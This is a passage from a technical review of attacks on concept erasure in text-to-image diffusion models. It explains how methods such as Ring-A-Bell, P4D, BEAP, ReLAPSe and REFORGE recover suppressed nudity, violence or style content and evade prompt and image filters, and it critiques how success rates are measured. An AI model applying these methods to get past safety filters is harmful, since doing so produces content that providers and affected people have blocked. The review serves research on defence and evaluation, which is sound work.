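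The Ring-A-Bell paper also tested P4D-N, which can read the target's weights, on the same nudity prompts. By the strict count, P4D-N succeeded against ESD on 21.05% of them, compared with 35.79% for Ring-A-Bell. By the more lenient classifier used in P4D's own paper, it reached 66.31%. The published table seems to have these two row labels swapped. An attack without the weights can evidently compete with one that has them, although the developers of the newer attack ran the older one. P4D-N's success rate also differed more between the two detectors than the two attacks differed under the strict count.

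### Suppression with and without the safety checker

Hsu and colleagues repeated these tests with the Stable Diffusion safety checker switched on. An attack then succeeds only if the model generates the forbidden image and the checker lets it through. Their results include the original model, so readers can compare suppression alone, the checker alone and both together. The table gives success rates in percent.

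| Model and prompts | Nudity, no checker | Nudity, checker | Violence, no checker | Violence, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, unmodified prompts | 52.63 | 7.37 | 60.4 | 56.8 |
| Original, Ring-A-Bell | 93.68 | 30.53 | 96.4 | 82.8 |
| ESD, unmodified prompts | 12.63 | 5.26 | 42.4 | 39.2 |
| ESD, Ring-A-Bell | 35.79 | 9.47 | 54.0 | 49.2 |
| ESD, Ring-A-Bell in three configurations | 55.79 | 22.11 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

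For nudity, ESD and the checker work better together than alone. With ESD alone, 35.79% of the Ring-A-Bell prompts still worked, compared with 30.53% with the checker alone and 9.47% with both. This is about what one would expect if the two protections worked independently. The checker let through roughly a third of the original model's nude pictures, and a third of the 34 that got past ESD would be about 11, close to the actual 9.

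The checker made little difference to violence. It blocked 12 of 135 pictures, which lowered the rate against ESD from 54% to 49.2%. It is surprising that it blocked any, because all 17 of its concepts are sexual. The blocked pictures may have contained some nudity, since Hsu and colleagues excluded only the violence prompts that produced nudity at least half the time. They may instead have been false alarms, like the swimsuit pictures in Rando and colleagues' trials.

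A filter therefore strengthens suppression only for the content it was built to recognise. If a provider had erased violence with ESD, adding this checker would have given almost no extra protection.

Hsu and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell in three configurations and counted a prompt as successful if any of them worked. With both protections on, this raised the nudity rate from 9.47% (9 of 95 prompts) to 22.11% (21 of 95). Part of that gain comes from having three attempts per prompt. In its single configuration, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 9 prompts with both protections on, compared with 5 for the unmodified prompts, and with only 95 prompts that difference could be due to chance.

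The same study tests SneakyPrompt, an attack on filters, against models that use suppression. SneakyPrompt replaces sensitive words in a prompt until a filter accepts the result. Against ESD, it succeeded on 12.63% of the nudity prompts, the same rate as unmodified prompts, and against SLD's strong and medium settings it did slightly worse than unmodified prompts. Hsu and colleagues explain that a suppressed model generates a harmless picture from an explicit prompt, the filter accepts the picture, and SneakyPrompt stops because acceptance is its criterion for success.

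### Prompts that transfer between suppressed models

P4D uses the target model's weights to search for prompts, but the prompts it finds are ordinary tokens that anyone can try on other models. Chin and colleagues took the P4D-N prompts that had worked on one suppressed model and tested them on the others. In the table, each column is the model they found the prompts on, each row is the model they tested them on, and each figure is the percentage of prompts that also worked there.

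| Tested on | Found on ESD | Found on SLD maximum | Found on SLD strong | Found on negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100 | 17.78 | 19.30 | 41.27 |
| SLD maximum | 94.90 | 100 | 71.93 | 71.43 |
| SLD strong | 96.94 | 83.33 | 100 | 71.43 |
| Negative prompt | 62.24 | 31.11 | 17.54 | 100 |
| No suppression | 81.12 | 55.56 | 47.37 | 90.48 |

Prompts found on ESD worked on SLD's maximum setting in 94.90% of cases, but prompts found on SLD worked on ESD in only 17.78%. Much of this gap is explained by how Chin and colleagues ran the search. In these tests they switched SLD's guidance off while searching, which left only the original model, so the search on SLD did not select for prompts that get around ESD's altered weights. SLD was also an easier target, since even shuffling the words of a prompt defeated its maximum setting more than a quarter of the time.

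With P4D-K, which keeps the original wording, the gap was smaller, with 91.06% in one direction and 32.56% in the other. Chin and colleagues also pooled the 405 prompts that P4D-N had found on the four models, and 37.28% of them worked on all four. These percentages cover only prompts that had already succeeded on at least one model, so they are much higher than the success rate an attacker would get starting from arbitrary prompts.

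In March 2024, Chin and colleagues took P4D-K prompts that had worked on all four suppressed models and tried them on other image generators. Of these prompts, 8.77% succeeded on DALL·E 3, 30.70% on Midjourney and 56.14% on SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion.

The shared text encoder cannot fully explain the transfer. The negative-prompt model in these tests was based on Stable Diffusion 2.0, which has a different text encoder from version 1.4, yet 62.24% of the ESD prompts worked on it. The rate was much higher for the two SLD models, which share ESD's encoder. Models trained on similar pictures and captions may associate similar words with a concept even when their encoders differ.

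Other evidence comes from AdvUnlearn, a suppression method that changes the text encoder. *ReLAPSe* cites results from an earlier paper in which Ring-A-Bell raised the nudity rate against ESD from 21.10% to 49.20% but lowered it against AdvUnlearn from 21.10% to 2.80%. The shared-encoder explanation would predict this, because a prompt chosen for its position in one encoder may well have a different position in another. But AdvUnlearn also trains on adversarial prompts, and these figures cannot show whether that training or the changed encoder caused the difference.

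### Attacks from 2026

Three newer attacks require different kinds of access. BEAP, from *Erased but Exploitable*, sends prompts to the suppressed model and uses only the pictures it returns. ReLAPSe needs more access because it uses the suppressed model's noise predictions. REFORGE (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sends a picture along with the prompt. The table shows their results on nudity. The tests used different suppression methods, prompts and detectors, so the success rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

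| | BEAP | ReLAPSe | REFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack alters | Text | Text | A picture sent with the text |
| Access to the target | Finished pictures | Noise predictions | Finished pictures |
| Suppression methods tested | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Budget per prompt | 100 pictures | Up to 1,000 training steps | 10 pictures |
| Average success, unmodified prompts | 27.2% | 24.3% | 47.7% |
| Average success, attack | 97.8% | 79.0% | 66.6% |

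In **BEAP**, a language model rewrites a request for the suppressed concept in ten different ways, and the suppressed model generates an image from each. Other programs score every image on three things: whether it shows the concept, how well it matches the original request and how good it looks. The language model then receives some of the prompts with their scores and writes ten new versions, for at most ten rounds. It also receives a list of ordinary words that lie close to the concept in a public text encoder. BEAP finds these words with the same averaged differences as Ring-A-Bell, but uses them as suggestions for the language model instead of as a target for random tokens.

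*Erased but Exploitable* tested BEAP on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 suppressed with the erasure methods ESD, UCE, MACE, SPM and Receler, using the 200 I2P prompts with the highest share of nudity. The search used the NudeNet detector to check whether a picture showed the concept. A search guided by one detector may find prompts whose pictures merely fool that detector, so the paper measures success with a second one, OpenNSFW2, which the search did not use. By this measure, BEAP succeeded on 95% to 99% of the prompts for each erasure method. Ring-A-Bell averaged 42%, but only 2% against MACE, compared with 12% for the unmodified prompts.

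The second detector makes it unlikely that BEAP merely exploited a flaw in NudeNet, but 97.8% still overstates how completely the suppression failed, because the original model produced nudity for only 50% of the unmodified prompts. Undoing the suppression alone cannot have nearly doubled that rate, so BEAP must also have written prompts that elicit nudity more effectively, or benefited from its many attempts.

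Making more pictures per prompt also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. The study reports separate average stopping points for its two definitions of success, which suggests that a prompt counted as a success as soon as any of its pictures passed the second detector. If, for illustration, a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, a set of 100 harmless pictures would contain at least one false alarm 63% of the time. BEAP usually needed fewer than 100 pictures, averaging 32.1 with failed searches counted as 100. When a picture also had to reach the thresholds for quality and for matching the request, BEAP's average success rate fell to 53.2%, and Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell to zero for all five methods.

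Some of these doubts don't apply to a smaller test on golf balls. After Receler suppressed the concept, none of 50 unmodified prompts produced a golf ball. BEAP succeeded on 92% of the prompts, compared with 8% for Ring-A-Bell, according to a classifier that had not guided the search.

**ReLAPSe.** This attack trains a language model to write the prompts, and the reward comes from the suppressed model's noise predictions for a picture of the forbidden concept. A program adds noise $\epsilon$ to the picture at $K$ different steps and measures how much a candidate prompt $c'$ improves on the prediction without any prompt:

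$$R(c') = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, t_k)\|_2^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, c', t_k)\|_2^2\Bigr)$$

If the true noise at one position is 0.5, the unconditional prediction 0.2 and the prediction with the prompt 0.4, the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.01 and the reward is 0.08. Training makes the language model more likely to write prompts that score above their batch's average. UnlearnDiffAtk also minimises the error with the prompt, but ReLAPSe requires only the value of this error, not the image model's gradients. ReLAPSe therefore requires less than full white-box access, but far more access than a service gives when it returns only finished images.

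When trained separately for each target picture, ReLAPSe succeeded on 98.59% to 100% of the nudity prompts for ESD, Forget-Me-Not, SPM and UCE. Its success rate was lower for three other methods, and lowest for EraseDiff, at 19.01%. The version that trains one language model for the whole set averaged 52.6% across the eight methods. Its success rate was much higher than UnlearnDiffAtk's on ESD (95.77% versus 73.24%) and AdvUnlearn (84.51% versus 21.83%), but lower on UCE (50.00% versus 79.58%), and it had no success against EraseDiff.

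In these rates, an attempt counts as a success if any of several sampled prompts works. The language model may also change the request drastically. In one of the paper's examples, the original prompt does not mention nudity, but the new one contains a plainly sexual description. As with BEAP, some of the successes may come from prompts that are more explicit than the originals.

**REFORGE.** Many image generators accept a picture as a starting point, and REFORGE uses this second input while leaving the text as it was. It takes a reference picture that shows the concept and reduces it to rough strokes of a few colours. It then adjusts the rough version so that its latent $z_{\text{adv}}$ moves closer to the latent $z_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference picture:

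$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\,\|z_{\text{ref}} - z_{\text{adv}}\|_2^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in the latent. The cross-attention maps of a public model show which regions belong to the concept, and the attack concentrates its changes there. All the gradients come from the public model, so the attack needs only finished pictures from the suppressed model. Making one adversarial picture takes about 35 seconds, compared with about 320 seconds for a Ring-A-Bell prompt on the same hardware.

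Zou and colleagues tested six suppression methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For parachutes, average success rose from 29.25% with the text alone to 70.36% with REFORGE. For Van Gogh's style it barely changed, from 71.17% to 74.99%, because the suppression had mostly failed before any attack. The largest gain for nudity was against AdvUnlearn, where the text alone succeeded on 4.66% of the prompts, Ring-A-Bell on 2.33% and REFORGE on 62.66%. A method that resists adversarial text can evidently still be vulnerable to adversarial pictures. MACE resisted both kinds of attack on nudity, and REFORGE succeeded on only 14.66% of the prompts, compared with 24.00% for the text alone.

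It is unclear how much REFORGE's success reveals about the suppressed model. The attacker starts from a picture of the forbidden concept, and the strokes keep its layout and main colours, so the input may supply part of what appears in the output. A model that had never learned the concept would be a useful comparison, as it was for Pham and colleagues' learned embeddings.

### Gibberish, fluent prompts and filters

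Suppression does not check whether a prompt makes sense, so random-looking tokens can work as well as a sentence, or better. A prompt filter can flag prompts because they look random, as the one in Jin and colleagues' benchmark did with nearly all of Ring-A-Bell's. Many of these prompts also contain leftover explicit words. When Hsu and colleagues tried their nudity prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and Gen-2 in 2023, the services blocked nearly all of them in their original form.

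*Erased but Exploitable* measures how odd the prompts are in two ways. One is a classifier that labels text as gibberish. The other is perplexity, which is higher the less probable a language model finds the text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 500 means that the language model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, equal to that of a choice among 500 equally likely tokens.

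| Prompts | Labelled as gibberish | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified I2P prompts | 51% | 505 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 100% | 4,736 |
| BEAP without the list of nearby words | 33% | 653 |
| BEAP | 26% | 569 |

The classifier caught every Ring-A-Bell prompt, but it also flagged about half of the unmodified I2P prompts. People who use image generators often write strings of keywords and artists' names instead of sentences, so a service that blocked everything this classifier flags would reject prompts from many of its users. Ring-A-Bell prompts and ordinary prompts differ widely in average perplexity. A perplexity threshold between the two might cause fewer false alarms, but the averages do not show how much the two groups overlap.

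Neither the gibberish classifier nor perplexity is of much use against BEAP. The classifier flagged BEAP's prompts only half as often as the unmodified ones, and the perplexity of the two sets was nearly the same. Looking for strange text therefore gives a filter no advantage against fluent prompts. A simple keyword filter may not help much either, because BEAP tells the language model not to use the main words for the subject.

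*Erased but Exploitable* does not test a filter based on the meaning of the prompt. Such a filter may catch fluent prompts, because they have to describe the picture in words that the image model can interpret, and a language model may be able to interpret them too. The sexual description in ReLAPSe's example would be very unlikely to get past it. Fluent text can sometimes pass such a filter, as it did with DACA, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase the request, but the forbidden content is usually lost. DACA only had to get past filters, while a prompt for a suppressed model behind a filter would have to sound harmless and also bring back a concept that the model tends to avoid.

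REFORGE avoids adversarial wording by pairing an ordinary text request with an adversarial image. A prompt filter is as likely to catch the text as it would be without an attack, but a provider would also have to check uploads to catch the image.

Filters on the finished image do not depend on how a prompt is worded, and BEAP's search makes its pictures easier for them to catch because it looks for ones that a nudity detector recognises with confidence. Its headline figure counts only pictures that OpenNSFW2 flagged, so a service that ran OpenNSFW2 on its output with the same threshold would have blocked all of them. The attacker would then need pictures that a person finds explicit but the detector does not, which are harder to find. *Erased but Exploitable* does not attempt this search because all its tests had the filters switched off.

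## Prompt datasets and what attack success rates measure

Published success rates for the same attack on the same suppression method can differ more than tenfold. For P4D against ESD with nudity prompts, reported rates include 50.65% for one variant in Chin and colleagues' own tests, 69.71% in *To Generate or Not?*, 21.05% by the strict count in the Ring-A-Bell paper and 5.26% in *Concept Score Relearning*. The tests used different prompts, numbers of pictures per prompt and detectors, and any of these can change a result greatly.

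### Where the I2P prompts come from

Most of these tests take their prompts for nudity and violence from I2P, which contains 4,703 prompts that real users wrote to make pictures. According to Chen and colleagues, the prompts come from Lexica, a website that stores AI-generated pictures with their prompts. The collectors searched Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases related to unsafe content, took the first 250 prompts for each and removed duplicates. The prompts average 20 tokens and cover seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. I2P also stores a seed with each prompt so different researchers can start from the same noise.

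Few of the prompts are openly offensive. Chen and colleagues scored them with the Perspective API, a Google service that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1, and only 1.51% scored 0.5 or higher. They then made one picture per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and human experts found nudity, violence or horror in 41.02% of the pictures. In a set of 500 posts from the message board 4chan, every post scored above 0.8, but only 23.13% of the resulting pictures were unsafe, probably because many of the posts express opinions and describe little that a model could draw.

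The collection method may explain why so many of the prompts contain no explicit word. Lexica lists pictures along with their prompts, so a search can presumably return a picture that fits the keyword even if the prompt does not contain that keyword. A prompt can also lead to an unsafe picture through suggestive phrasing or symbols.

This makes I2P a harder test for keyword filters, but it also makes the category labels unreliable. Jin and colleagues had five annotators relabel every prompt and settled cases without a majority through group discussion. The annotators classed 36.3% of the prompts as safe or irrelevant text and 35.1% as copyright, a category the original labels lack. They classed only 2.6% as sexual, compared with 17.7% under the original labels.

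Chen and colleagues' experts, by contrast, found nudity in 15.52% of the pictures. The two results are compatible because Jin and colleagues' annotators read the prompts rather than looking at the pictures. They also seem to have allowed only one label per prompt, so a prompt that asks for a copyrighted character and hints at nudity might count only as copyright. Even so, most of the nude pictures probably came from prompts that a reader would not call sexual.

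### Choosing a subset

If even the original model makes a harmless picture from a prompt, the prompt reveals little about suppression. Researchers therefore select the I2P prompts that suit their test, and they do it in different ways:

| Attack | Nudity prompts | Selection | Success of unmodified prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 142 | Original model generates nudity | 20.42% on ESD |
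| Ring-A-Bell | 95 | Original model often generates nudity | 12.63% on ESD |
| BEAP | 200 | Highest share of nudity in I2P | 27.2% on average over five methods |
| P4D | 361 for ESD | Unsafe on the original, safe on ESD | 0% by construction |

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang and colleagues say they confirmed that the original model generates the unwanted content and the suppressed models do not. The second claim cannot be true of every prompt, since a fifth of the unmodified nudity prompts succeeded against ESD. The average success rate fell to 14.01% when random seeds replaced the stored ones. This drop would be expected if the prompts were included partly because their stored seeds produced nude pictures.

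Chin and colleagues selected prompts separately for each target. They began with 854 nudity prompts and made three pictures per prompt with each model. They kept a prompt only if the original model made at least one unsafe picture and the suppressed model made none. Every later success is therefore on a prompt that did not succeed unmodified, but the selection leaves out prompts that had already bypassed the suppression.

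ESD and SLD start from the same original model, so about the same prompts should have been unsafe before suppression. The difference in the number selected then shows how many each method handled safely before the attack:

| | ESD | SLD maximum | SLD strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts selected | 361 | 204 | 112 |
| Success rate, both P4D variants combined | 66.58% | 52.66% | 55.29% |
| Prompts that stayed safe, approximately | 121 | 97 | 50 |

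ESD has the highest attack success rate of the three, making it the weakest by that measure, but it also kept the most originally unsafe prompts safe both before and after the attack. SLD's strong setting has a lower success rate than ESD partly because it had already failed on at least 249 prompts that were left out of its test.

### Object, style and ready-made adversarial prompts

Prompts for testing objects and styles usually name the subject explicitly. Zhang and colleagues chose object classes that are easy to tell apart from Imagenette, a small collection of labelled photographs. They had GPT-4 write 50 prompts for each class and checked that the original model could draw the objects. For Van Gogh's style, they used 50 prompts, following the tests in the ESD paper.

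Few of these prompts work unmodified because they contain the name that the suppression targets. Against ESD, 2% of the tench prompts succeeded, compared with 20.42% of the nudity prompts.

The size of a set can also be misleading. Chin and colleagues' French horn set has 305 entries, but they started from ten copies of one prompt with different seeds and enlarged the set by adding seeds. After their selection, 200 entries remained, and P4D-N succeeded on 62.62% of them. This is good evidence about different starting noises but little evidence about different ways of asking for a French horn.

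Other test sets contain prompts that are already adversarial. MMA-Diffusion provides a list of 1,000, which other researchers can try on a model without running the attack. Jin and colleagues use 2,000 prompts from this source, in an adversarial version and a sanitised one that omits words not found in a dictionary. GPT-4o-mini, used as a prompt filter, caught 98.5% of the adversarial version and 87.9% of the sanitised one. A keyword filter caught about 13% of each.

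These results concern filters. MMA-Diffusion's search for prompts did not target ESD or any other particular model with suppressed concepts, so a low success rate for its prompts on such a model would be weak evidence that the suppression is robust.

### Pre-attack success and the denominator

Zhang and colleagues report the attack success rate as the sum of a pre-attack rate, which covers prompts that work unmodified, and a post-attack rate, which covers prompts that work only after the attack has changed them. A high total can therefore mean that the attack is effective or that the suppression was already poor.

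The 50 Van Gogh prompts make this easy to see. A style classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 1 of the 50 pictures from ESD before the attack and in 16 after UnlearnDiffAtk. For UCE, the count rose from 31 to 47. The attack gained 15 prompts in the first case and 16 in the second, so it appears about equally effective against both methods. But ESD had 49 prompts left that could change from safe to unsafe, and UCE had only 19. If $b$ is the success rate before the attack and $a$ the rate after it, the share of safe prompts that the attack converted is

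$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

| Suppression method | Before | After | Points added | Safe prompts converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 30 | 31% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10% | 56% | 46 | 51% |
| UCE | 62% | 94% | 32 | 84% |

Ablating Concepts is missing from this table because its published rate after the attack is 77%. With 50 prompts, each prompt counts for two percentage points, so an odd percentage is impossible.

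For someone worried about copies of Van Gogh's style, the total is the relevant figure, and UCE's 94% is worse than ESD's 32%. The share converted is a better measure of how easily an attack breaks the existing protection, but it can be based on very few prompts. For UCE it is 16 out of 19, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 97%.

Some papers do not count prompts at all. Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, a method that moves the vectors of unsafe phrases towards safe ones, define the attack success rate as the percentage of pictures that a detector flags. Chen and colleagues compare the number of unsafe pictures from the suppressed model, $N$, with the number from the original, $N_{\text{original}}$:

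$$\text{erasure proportion} = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

If the original model makes 400 unsafe pictures from 1,000 prompts and the suppressed model makes 100, the erasure proportion is 75%, although the suppressed model still fails on 10% of the prompts. The proportion is negative if the suppressed model makes more unsafe pictures than the original.

### Pictures per prompt and number of prompts

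A prompt gets more chances to succeed when researchers generate several pictures and count it as unsafe if any of them is. If each picture is unsafe with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $k$ pictures is unsafe is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.2$, this gives 20% for one picture, 36% for two, 49% for three and 89% for ten. The main Ring-A-Bell test used one picture per prompt, *T2I-RiskyPrompt* uses two and Chin and colleagues use three, so the same model could score differently on each without any change in its behaviour.

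The same arithmetic applies to the random-seed result for ESD. An average success rate of 14.01% per attempt could mean that about 14% of the prompts always work and the rest never do, in which case trying more seeds would not help. It could also mean that every prompt works 14% of the time, in which case someone who tried 40 seeds would almost always get at least one nude picture.

Chance also matters because the test sets are small. For a success rate $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ prompts, an approximate 95% interval is

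$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 34 of 95 prompts against ESD, a rate of 35.8% with a 95% margin of error of 9.6 percentage points. The margin is 7 points for UnlearnDiffAtk's 76.05% on 142 nudity prompts, 13 points for the 32% on 50 Van Gogh prompts, and about 3 points for the 80.82% on 756 violence prompts.

P4D succeeded against ESD on 30% of the Van Gogh prompts, one prompt fewer than UnlearnDiffAtk, so this test cannot show which attack is better. When two attacks run on the same prompts, a paired comparison can be more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but it requires knowing which prompts only one attack succeeded on. None of these margins accounts for detector errors.

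### Detectors and their errors

NudeNet gives a confidence score to each exposed body part it detects. Researchers choose which body parts count and the score above which a picture is classed as unsafe (0.45 in Chin and colleagues' tests). NudeNet can also detect feet, armpits and bellies, so counting every detection would class many beach photographs as unsafe. The strict counts in the Ring-A-Bell paper and *Concept Score Relearning* include only four or five explicit categories.

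Chen and colleagues report that NudeNet was 81.8% accurate when compared with human labels for 8,015 pictures. Annotators found nudity in only 16.04% of the pictures, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored higher, at about 84%. For their own benchmark, Chen and colleagues chose a model that answers questions about pictures, such as whether a picture shows violence. They count a picture as unsafe if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.5. On horror, this model found 94.75% of the pictures that people had labelled as horror, while a classifier from an earlier study found 16.04%.

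Researchers often use Q16 for violence and other harms besides nudity. In Jin and colleagues' test on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures, it caught 40.95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.35% of the harmless ones. If $r$ is the true share of unsafe pictures, a detector with these error rates would report

$$0.4095\,r + 0.0635\,(1-r)$$

If suppression lowered the true share from 60% to 20%, the reported share would fall from 27.1% to 13.3%, so a 40-point drop would look like a drop of about 14 points.

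The example probably exaggerates the problem for violence, because the test pictures covered many kinds of harm. When Zhang and colleagues used Q16 as a filter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, it lowered the share of successful prompts from 67.6% to 18.0% for bloody content, but only from 97.6% to 83.4% for explicit pornography. Q16 is therefore a reasonable choice for filtering blood but not nudity.

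Object and style classifiers involve similar choices. Chin and colleagues counted a car only if a vehicle detector was at least 70% confident. For Van Gogh's style, Zhang and colleagues, in *To Generate or Not?*, trained a classifier on WikiArt paintings to choose among 129 styles. They thought requiring Van Gogh as the first choice was too strict, so they also counted pictures for which he was among the first three. This raised UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against ESD from 32% to 76%, and the pre-attack rate from 2% to 16%. Among prompts that were safe before the attack, the share it converted rose from 31% to 71%. Whether ESD mostly withstood the attack therefore depends on which cutoff is used.

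Human review corrects only some of a detector's errors if people see only the pictures it flagged. Jin and colleagues' human-verified success rate counts a picture only if both GPT-4o and the annotators label it harmful, so it removes GPT-4o's false alarms but cannot recover harmful pictures that GPT-4o missed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this verification lowered DACA's rate from 8.25% to 8.00% and Ring-A-Bell's from 0.50% to zero.

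Jin and colleagues also define success differently from how they calculate it. Their definition requires the picture to match the original request, but they leave this condition out of the success rate and score the match separately. Some of the counted successes may therefore show something harmful that the attacker did not ask for.

When the same detector guides an attack's search and scores the result, its errors bias the score in the attack's favour, so BEAP uses a second detector for its final score. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk search by comparing noise predictions, and P4D then chooses among its candidates by how closely their images resemble the original, so neither search directly selects for NudeNet's mistakes. A similar bias can favour the defence, because developers who train a model to satisfy a classifier and then test it with the same classifier will overestimate how safe it is.

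### Replaying a list or searching afresh

An attack paper normally reports a new search against each suppressed model. A later paper may instead reuse prompts from an earlier search on every model, so that all of them get the same test. This takes little compute, but the prompts may miss weaknesses that a search against each model would find.

In *To Generate or Not?*, Zhang and colleagues took the nudity prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk had produced for ESD and tried them on Forget-Me-Not, where 81.69% worked. Running UnlearnDiffAtk directly on Forget-Me-Not succeeded for 97.89% of prompts. With P4D as the attack, the figures were 83.80% and 97.89%. Both tests include prompts that would have worked without any attack, so the difference is probably larger among prompts that needed one.

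The gap can be much wider. Chen and colleagues replayed 150 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity and found that AdvUnlearn removed 92.05% of the unsafe pictures. But ReLAPSe, which searches against the suppressed model, succeeded on 84.51% of its nudity prompts against AdvUnlearn. The studies used different prompts and measures, and ReLAPSe tries several candidates per prompt, but the second result would still have been hard to predict from the first. Resisting a replayed list is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, although a successful replay does prove that it is vulnerable.

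The terms "black-box" and "white-box" often obscure this difference. For example, three different descriptions of the Ring-A-Bell attack are defensible. Ring-A-Bell describes it as model-agnostic and Chen and colleagues call it black-box, since it never uses the image model, while Jin and colleagues list it as white-box because it needs the weights of a text encoder.

Reusing a list of attack prompts adds to the confusion, because anyone can enter prompts from a white-box search such as P4D's into a model whose weights they cannot see. *SteerDiff* tests its method against P4D, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt. When a defence alters the prompt's vectors, it matters whether the search could take those changes into account, and the attack's name does not show this. It is clearer to state what the search could access, which model it ran on and which model received the prompts.

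### Three newer benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare many safety measures under common conditions. They cover different parts of the problem:

| | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* | *JailbreakDiffBench* | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 6,432 | 3,750, plus 2,000 adversarial | 5,637 in four sets |
| Harmless prompts for testing filters | None | 10,000 | None |
| Internal mechanisms tested | 9 | None | 13 |
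| External filters tested | 5 | 12 for prompts, 7 for images | None |
| Attacks | 5, against filters | 5, against filters | Replayed Ring-A-Bell prompts |

In Chen and colleagues' results, a method's performance on ordinary prompts poorly predicts its performance under attack. The table gives the erasure proportion for nudity on I2P and on the Ring-A-Bell list, using the same version of each method for both. Higher values mean better suppression.

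| Suppression method | I2P | Ring-A-Bell list |
|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 83.06% | 6.02% |
| SLD medium | 67.24% | 2.97% |
| SLD maximum | 96.96% | 93.85% |
| ESD-u | 64.00% | 44.33% |
| UCE | 64.60% | 49.45% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72.11% | 92.05% |

Negative prompts do better than ESD-u on I2P but far worse on the adversarial list. SLD's maximum setting does best on both, but it makes ordinary pictures somewhat worse.

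The results also depend on how many concepts a method has to suppress at once. When Chen and colleagues gave ESD-u fourteen keywords for nudity, violence and horror together, the erasure proportion on I2P for all three themes was only 6.40%. They suspect that ESD's settings need adjusting for each concept. The low score may therefore partly reflect the settings, and it does not contradict the much better results that Gandikota and colleagues obtained for nudity alone.

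*T2I-RiskyPrompt* extends the comparison to 14 kinds of content, including logos, cartoon characters and political figures. Zhang and colleagues collected 12,251 prompts, had GPT-4o rewrite them in clear language, and removed near-duplicates and ineffective ones. They also recorded what makes each picture risky, and a small vision-language model checks new pictures for those elements, with a reported accuracy of 91.8%. By their measure, I2P prompts produce risky pictures 32.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for their own prompts.

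No internal mechanism that Zhang and colleagues tested worked well for every category. SLD lowered the attack success rate from 74.2% to 17.9% for violence, but only from 97.6% to 87.4% for pornography. SPEED, which edits weights directly, lowered the rate from 91.4% to 20.1% for political figures, but the rate for copyrighted characters rose slightly, from 82.6% to 85.4%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty with copyright to the variety of the pictures, which share no visual feature that a method could suppress.

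External filters appear much more effective in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* than in *JailbreakDiffBench*. A keyword filter lowered the average success rate in the former from 79.0% to 11.9%, whereas the one tested in the latter caught only 15.6% of harmful and adversarial prompts. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the *T2I-RiskyPrompt* prompts to state the risky content clearly and compiled a keyword list for each category, which made filtering unusually easy. Their conclusion that risks are easier to detect in prompts than in images may therefore not hold for prompts like those in I2P.

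*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested five attacks and confirmed that each filter has its own weakness. MMA-Diffusion's invented words got past the keyword filter in many categories but did worst against a classifier that considers the meaning of the text. Attacks that use a language model to write metaphorical descriptions did better against that classifier. Combining all the filters left an average success rate of 8.9% when no attack was applied, and some attacks still got through.

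### Results on newer models

Both benchmarks that include internal mechanisms tested them only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their rankings of the methods could change on another model. The evidence on newer models mostly concerns what they generate without added suppression and how well filters protect them.

For four of the eight open models in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, the table shows the percentage of prompts that produced at least one risky image in two attempts.

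| Model | Average of 14 kinds | Explicit pornography | Illegal trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.0 | 97.6 | 52.6 |
| SDXL | 82.0 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 92.3 | 83.4 | 91.6 |
| FLUX | 88.9 | 95.5 | 78.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier, since they follow complicated requests better. The figures for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX may be too high, because these two models were used to decide which prompts to keep. But three other recent models that were not used for that selection also averaged 88% to 90%. The trend does not hold for pornography, where Stable Diffusion 1.4 has the highest rate of all eight models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and PixArt have built-in measures against pornography.

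Findings about filters seem to carry over well from one image model to another. Jin and colleagues tested the same two filters with seven models, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Across all seven, MMA-Diffusion's success rate stayed between 4.25% and 5.25%, and SneakyPrompt's between 6.75% and 8.25%. DACA's varied more, from 4.75% to 8.25%, but with 400 prompts this is a difference of only 14 successes. The choice of model matters less because the filters stop most of the attacks.

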